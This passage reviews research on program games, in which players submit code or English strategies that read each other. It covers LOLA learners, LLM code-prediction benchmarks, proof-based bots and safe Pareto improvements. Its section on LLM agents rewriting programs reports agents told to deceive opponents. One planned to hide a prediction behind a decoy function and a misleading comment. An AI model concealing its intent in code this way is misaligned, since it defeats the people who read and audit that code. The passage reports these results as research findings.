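Looking ahead helps much less in Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve. With two naive learners, one ends up going straight and the other swerving. If one LOLA learner uses η = 3 and the other η = 1, the first averages 33.0 and the second 9.8. With a simplified version of LOLA or SOS and a large η, each learner predicts that the other will swerve, so both go straight, which is the worst outcome for both. Transparency can make cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine who gives way when players prefer different equilibria.

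### Can language models predict what a program will do?

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites Hutter's paper as showing that transparent learners do not reach cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is true only of the naive learners. The experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* use language models, which can read and write ordinary code. They begin by testing how well the models read it.

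The test, SPARC, contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them use randomness. A model reads one program and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. To check whether the predictions rely on the code itself or only on familiar names such as "TitForTat", Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner made a second version with the comments removed and the class names hidden. In a third version, they replaced nearly all names with random strings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last four models were prompted to reason step by step, which the first two do without a prompt.

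| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

Reasoning affected accuracy more than names did. Without the prompt to reason, Mistral Small got 40.2% of the original programs right, worse than tossing a coin. Programs that randomize their moves were harder to predict, but the benchmark may exaggerate their difficulty, because the correct answer comes from playing the ten rounds. A program that defects with probability 10% in each round cooperates throughout in about 35% of matches, so no reader could be sure of the answer.

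All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current models. The task is also easier than the one in a program game, because the strategies respond to past moves rather than to the opponent's text, and the model has to predict them against only one very simple opponent.

### Language models that rewrite their programs

In the main experiment, two agents built on Kimi K2 play each other through programs that they rewrite nine times. Each version plays a ten-round match. Before writing a new version, an agent sees the opponent's previous program and the full history of earlier matches. It then describes a strategy in English and implements it in Python. When a program runs, it receives the opponent's current source code and the moves made so far.

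The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in each round, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid and earn one point for any coin they pick up. If a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points, so a cooperative player leaves those coins alone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three objectives:

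- Payoff-maximising agents should maximise their score.
- Cooperative agents should do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but may defend themselves.
- Deceptive agents should do so and may mislead the opponent, including through the appearance of their code.

Each pairing played ten times. All three types generally earned most against cooperative agents. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. Payoff-maximising agents did best in the Coin Game, while the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied with the pairing. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

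Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. In its labels, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely. GPT-4o also saw the agents' English plans, but the opponents did not, so some of these feints may be recognisable only from the plans.

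One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide the prediction behind a decoy function and a misleading comment. The program it then wrote contains neither, so anyone who reads the code can see the prediction.

The programs used the opponent's source code most in the first match, when the agents had no earlier program to study. After that, the programs relied more on the history of play, and the agents read the code themselves between matches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they grew more complex until the end, when their complexity fell slightly.

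In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without any coordination between the two authors. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, programs cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two independently written CliqueBots, by contrast, would always defect. But the prompt also recommended tit-for-tat as a fallback, which would produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that the programs recognised each other.

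### What "approximate program equilibrium" means here

In the theory, the programs play only once, so any cooperation must come from reading each other's code. In a ten-round match, a program can use tit-for-tat to reward and punish earlier moves without reading the opponent's code, and the agents' programs largely did this in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Two tit-for-tat programs are not an exact program equilibrium of the ten-round game. They cooperate throughout and get 30 points each, but a program that copies tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. The agents know how long the match is, so they could write such a program. To prevent this, a program must either read its opponent's code and find the planned defection, or cooperate only if that code matches an agreed text.

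Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use "approximate program equilibrium" more loosely, for a stable population. They calculate the average payoff of each type of agent against each other type, and then simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. If xᵢ is the share of type i, A the table of average payoffs and x the list of all three shares, the share changes at the rate

xᵢ × ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx),

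which is its size times the difference between its payoff and the population's average. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents take over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one are stable, so the starting mixture matters.

This analysis compares only three sets of instructions given to one model. In an exact program equilibrium, no possible program would be a better reply, and nobody searched for a better reply outside those three. Duclaux and colleagues also simulate evolution and compare only the programs in a fixed library. A stable population of deceptive agents does not have to consist entirely of defectors, because tit-for-tat may still earn the highest payoff for agents permitted to deceive.

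Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, come closer to searching for a best reply. A language model reads the opponent's source code, writes a reply, tests it and revises it using the score and any errors. Then the other player does the same. This worked in several coordination games and in a game where agents gather food together. The players in those games gain by working together, so the experiments do not test whether the method could sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a best reply to CooperateBot, for example, is to defect.

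### Newer models and strategies in plain English

Glass's experiment in August 2026 used newer models and no programs. Each strategy is a short document in English, and a language model reads both players' documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires. In each encounter, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. Every pair of strategies meets in both roles, so each match amounts to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Glass values v units at ln(1 + v), so a dictator who shares gives up 0.68 and the other player gains 3.43. Cooperation therefore requires a smaller sacrifice relative to the benefit than with the usual payoffs, where a player gives up one unit and the other gains two.

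Nine strategies played one another and themselves, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the decisions. The table shows the top three and bottom two.

| Strategy | Rule for sharing | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those who are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
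| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The choice of model made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78. Claude Fable 5's safety filters mistakenly blocked eight rounds involving Chivalry, so Claude Opus 4.8 decided those. This agreement is encouraging because readers of English can ignore differences in wording that would stop two CliqueBots from cooperating.

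When Mirror meets its own copy, however, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, as with the conditional cooperators of van der Hoek and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing, but unlike FairBot and εGroundedFairBot, Mirror cooperates with its copy only if the model reading it chooses to share.

Conditional cooperators can also conflict over how to treat other players. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports selfish players, and Chivalry takes from the coalition because the coalition takes from Generous. In Glass's simulated populations with strong selection, about 80% of random starting mixtures led to a population in which the coalition survived and Generous almost disappeared. The rest led to a population in which Chivalry protected Generous. Both populations cooperate almost completely.

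Glass's models interpret strategies but do not choose them in order to win. The experiment also guarantees that a player acts on its published document, whereas two companies exchanging descriptions of their AI systems could not assume that the systems would act as described.

Other experiments change what models know or the rules they play under. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling models how similar the other player is can induce cooperation, and *CoopEval* (2026) adds mechanisms such as mediation to one-shot dilemmas. According to Glass, *CoopEval* found that models that reason better defect more readily in one-shot games without these mechanisms. Glass suggests adding published strategies to the benchmark, which would show whether the same models cooperate when they can read each other's plans.

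In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote 9,216 strategies as code, half under instructions to be collective and half to be selfish. These programs respond to past play, not to their opponents' source code. Neither this experiment nor Glass's has newer models write programs for the case the theory describes, a single game in which each program reads the other.

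## Whether different programs cooperate, and which equilibrium is reached

Players who write their programs separately often choose different designs. One might submit a program that searches for proofs, and the other a program that simulates its opponent. Even if each program cooperates with its own copy, the two may not cooperate with each other.

### Proof search against simulation

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that, with suitable settings, any two of the programs DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best reply to each of the four is to cooperate with it, so every such pair is also a program equilibrium.

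The argument for DUPOC and εGroundedFairBot has five steps. Let P be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with εGroundedFairBot, and S the statement that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DUPOC.

1. ⊢ □S → P, because DUPOC cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
2. ⊢ P → S, because εGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's action.
3. ⊢ □S → S, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ S, by Löb's theorem.
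5. DUPOC finds the proof of S and cooperates. εGroundedFairBot runs DUPOC, gets C and cooperates too.

Oesterheld remarks that playing against εGroundedFairBot is essentially like playing against a copy. Line 2 needs some care because Peano arithmetic describes numbers rather than coin flips. The note therefore treats a random program as a deterministic one that also receives an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright when the first n bits are all 0. Line 2 then holds whether or not the string starts with n 0s. The note mostly ignores limits on proof length. With a limit, the match can take as long as DUPOC's whole search, because εGroundedFairBot has to run it.

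CIMCIC searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates. Against εGroundedFairBot, this implication follows directly from the code, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

The original PrudentBot would defect against every εGroundedFairBot, because it requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If one programmer chooses θ = 0.99 and the other chooses ε = 0.05, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.1 on average, while εGroundedFairBot gets 0.95.

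CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. The table gives the row program's action first. D* means that the program plays C with probability ε and D otherwise. The two CliqueBots have identical texts, and DUPOC has a large enough budget to act as FairBot would.

| | CliqueBot | DUPOC | εGroundedFairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | C, C | D, D | D, D* | D, C | D, D |
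| **DUPOC** | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| **εGroundedFairBot** | D*, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | D*, D |
| **CooperateBot** | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, D | D, D | D, D* | D, C | D, D |

CliqueBot defects against every program except an exact copy of itself. Suppose a player expects the opponent to submit an identical CliqueBot with probability q and DUPOC otherwise. The player's expected payoff is then 1 + q from submitting CliqueBot and 2 − q from submitting DUPOC, so CliqueBot is the better choice only if q is above 1/2.

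Oesterheld calls the compatibility results reassuring, and they remove much of the need to agree on a design. But they assume readable code. If a large neural network follows εGroundedFairBot's rule, there may be no usable proof that it does, as Cooper and colleagues warn. Without such a proof, DUPOC defects, and the network, which simulates DUPOC, nearly always defects as well. Two such networks would still cooperate with each other.

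### Eight programs and three groups of equilibria

Even if all these designs cooperate, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are the unequal agreements in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Duclaux and colleagues studied a game in which players choose from the researchers' library of eight programs, and each program reads its opponent's full code. They examined which equilibria exist and which ones a population reaches. Each player again gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

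Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, the library contains four programs that simulate their opponent. The last three of these come from the 2013 LessWrong tournament:

- TitForTatBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- OBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- DBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
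- EBot cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot and also cooperates either with CooperateBot or in a further simulated match.

Players may choose their programs at random. The equilibria form three separate groups.

| Probability of mutual cooperation | What each player submits | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DUPOC, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 2 |
| 11/18 | CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third, EBot a sixth | 1.5 |
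| 0 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot up to a third of the time | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. A player's payoffs against each of the three programs in the first group explain why.

| Player submits | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
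| **Any of these three** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **DBot or EBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose the opponent submits CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DUPOC the rest of the time. DefectBot must not earn more than 2, so 3c ≤ 2. The same is true of OBot, so 2c + 3t ≤ 2. Adding a third of the second inequality to a ninth of the first gives c + t ≤ 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9, so the opponent submits DUPOC with probability at least 1/9.

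To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures of programs, in which the more successful programs spread. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC survived together in 955 populations. DUPOC survived in all 1,000, with a final share of at least 15%.

Mutual defection does not last in these populations because a few DUPOCs can spread among defectors. A DUPOC earns 0 against DefectBot, as another DefectBot would, but it earns 2 against another DUPOC. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because a single player who switched to DUPOC would gain nothing.

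### How much depends on the library

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other libraries. The three groups had the same probabilities of mutual cooperation in all of them, but not every population cooperated.

| Library | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CUPOD | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten programs, with CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot added | 97.5% |
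| Twelve programs, with CIMCIC and DIMDID added as well | 100% |

DupocTrollBot causes the exceptions. It defects if it can prove that its opponent is exactly DUPOC(k), and it cooperates with every other program, even DefectBot. DefectBot therefore earns 3 against it while DUPOC earns 0, so DUPOC can become so rare that it hardly ever meets a copy of itself. CIMCIC solves this problem in the largest library because DupocTrollBot cooperates with it.

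The result depends on DUPOC, which all four libraries contain. Without it, the other seven original programs have no fully cooperative equilibrium. To deter both DefectBot and OBot, each player would have to submit CUPOD or OBot some of the time, and those two programs defect against each other and against copies of themselves. The simulated populations also start with some DUPOCs, but real authors might not write any.

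Two of the outcomes used in the analysis, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot, are unproved. DUPOC can cooperate in these matches only if it can prove, within its budget, that its own search against DefectBot fails. The results above assume that it can't, so DUPOC defects and gets 3. If it can, both pairs cooperate, there are five groups of equilibria instead of three, and 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended.

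### When the players want different equilibria

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players have an obvious common target. Other games have several efficient outcomes, in which neither player can do better without the other doing worse, and the players disagree about which is best. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants have to arrange a meeting, which happens only if both assistants choose the same slot.

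| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

Each player could submit a stubborn program, which always chooses that player's own favourite slot, or a flexible program, which does the same unless the opponent's program is the stubborn one, in which case it chooses the opponent's favourite. The flexible program avoids a clash with a stubborn one, but this rewards stubbornness. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit the flexible program with probability q and the stubborn one otherwise, the stubborn program earns player 1 an average of 3q, the flexible one 1 − q, and one that always chooses slot 2 earns 1. The stubborn program is therefore player 1's best choice if q is above 1/3. If each player thinks the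 other will be flexible with probability above 1/3, both submit stubborn programs and get 0.

Each stubborn program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. Economists call this a subjective equilibrium. A pair of stubborn programs is not a program equilibrium, since either player would gain by submitting a program that gives way, but the players can no longer change their programs by the time the programs read each other's code. DUPOC doesn't help either, because the slot that counts as cooperating has to be settled before a program can look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

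### Making failure less costly

One response is to reduce the damage when bargaining fails, without changing how the players bargain. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers players who send representatives to play for them. By default, the representatives play the original game as well as they can. The players may instead agree to give them different instructions, such as to use only some of their strategies or to value outcomes differently. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they leave every player at least as well off as under the default, however the representatives would have played, and sometimes better off.

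The meeting example has a simple one. The two people could agree to meet in slot 3 whenever their assistants fail to agree, while telling the assistants to still treat failure as worth 0. If the assistants would have agreed on a slot, nothing changes, and if they would have clashed, each person gets 1 instead of 0. Nobody has to predict how the assistants will bargain, but the argument assumes that the assistants play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explores what follows from this assumption.

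Finding a safe Pareto improvement may take a lot of computation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study several kinds of commitment, including ones that others can verify only after the game. In some cases, efficient algorithms can decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but other cases are NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method.

### Programs that renegotiate

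DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build the improvement into the programs, so that players don't have to agree on instructions first. Each program consists of a default program and a renegotiation rule, which assigns to every outcome one that is at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the opponent's program also has this form. If it doesn't, run the default program against it.
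2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both renegotiation rules replace that outcome with the same new one, play it. Otherwise, play the default action.

If two stubborn players have rules that replace a clash with slot 3, each gets 1. Players are also willing to use such programs if they are sure that opponents won't punish them for it. This means that if renegotiation fails, the opponent treats the new program as it would have treated the default. Adding a renegotiation rule then changes the outcome only if the two rules agree, and in that case it can only help.

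But the rules may conflict. Player 1 might want to replace a clash with slot 1, while player 2 wants to replace it with slot 2, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

They argue that players will always accept enough outcomes to guarantee each player a minimum payoff, which is that player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game, this minimum is 1 for both. Suppose that two stubborn programs clash and that the players can also randomise between slots together. Player 1 then also accepts every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. Both added sets include (1, 1), so each player gets at least 1. Player 1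 gives up little by doing this, because player 2 could have got 1 by conceding.

A player's set must be able to depend on the opponent's set. Suppose the two sets would otherwise have overlapped at an outcome worth 2 to player 1 and 0.7 to player 2. If player 1 had accepted (1, 1) unconditionally, the selection rule might have chosen (1, 1) instead, leaving player 1 with 1 rather than 2.

The guarantee is worth much more in some games than in others. In Hutter's version of Chicken, it is 0, the payoff of a driver who swerves alone, which is much better than the −30 from a crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest efficient payoff is that of a lone cooperator, also 0, which is less than the 1 any player can get by defecting. The guarantee also doesn't ensure an efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with certain beliefs will never do better than the guaranteed minimum.

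### Objections

The most serious difficulty is that players may bargain harder when failure costs them less. Without renegotiation, being stubborn in the meeting game earns 3q, so a player who thinks q is below 1/3 concedes and gets 1. If a clash leads to slot 3 anyway, being stubborn earns

3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q,

which is more than 1 for any q above zero. Both players then insist on their own slots and get 1 each, although a concession by either would have given them 1 and 3. This doesn't contradict the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, which compares outcomes for the same default programs. But it means that the improvement can change which defaults people choose.

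The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote their paper, discusses this problem in a research agenda. It distinguishes two conditions on a player's demands. The first is that the demands are the same as they would have been if the opponent had refused to take part. Programs that renegotiate meet this condition when players submit them simultaneously, because the default programs make the same demands either way. The second is that the demands are the same as they would have been if the player had known in advance that the opponent would refuse. The player in the calculation above violates the second condition, because without the prospect of slot 3 that player would have conceded. Researchers disagree about whether this condition is necessary.

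The agenda also identifies a flaw in the 2024 construction. A program that accepts the extra outcomes offers them to any opponent of the right form, however aggressively that opponent bargains, so the opponent risks little by demanding more. The 2024 paper assumed that players could rule out this kind of response. Offering the extra outcomes only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of the offer would probably fix the flaw, but nobody has published a proof.

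Another objection, from Oesterheld, is that an arrangement that is better than the default isn't necessarily better than every other option, so the players need a further reason to choose it. For example, two people who can agree to meet in slot 3 after a clash could perhaps also agree to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which would give each of them 2 on average.

The results also assume that players commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. A player who can publish a commitment first may be able to influence the other's choice, and an AI system or a company may not be able to show how it would have acted in other circumstances. Each program also has to recognise that the other has the right form. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it can check this from the text, and that the players share a selection rule. They compare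 choosing the rule to choosing a common programming language, since neither player has much reason to prefer one over another. But two programmers who never discussed a standard might write programs that fail to recognise each other and so fall back on their stubborn defaults.
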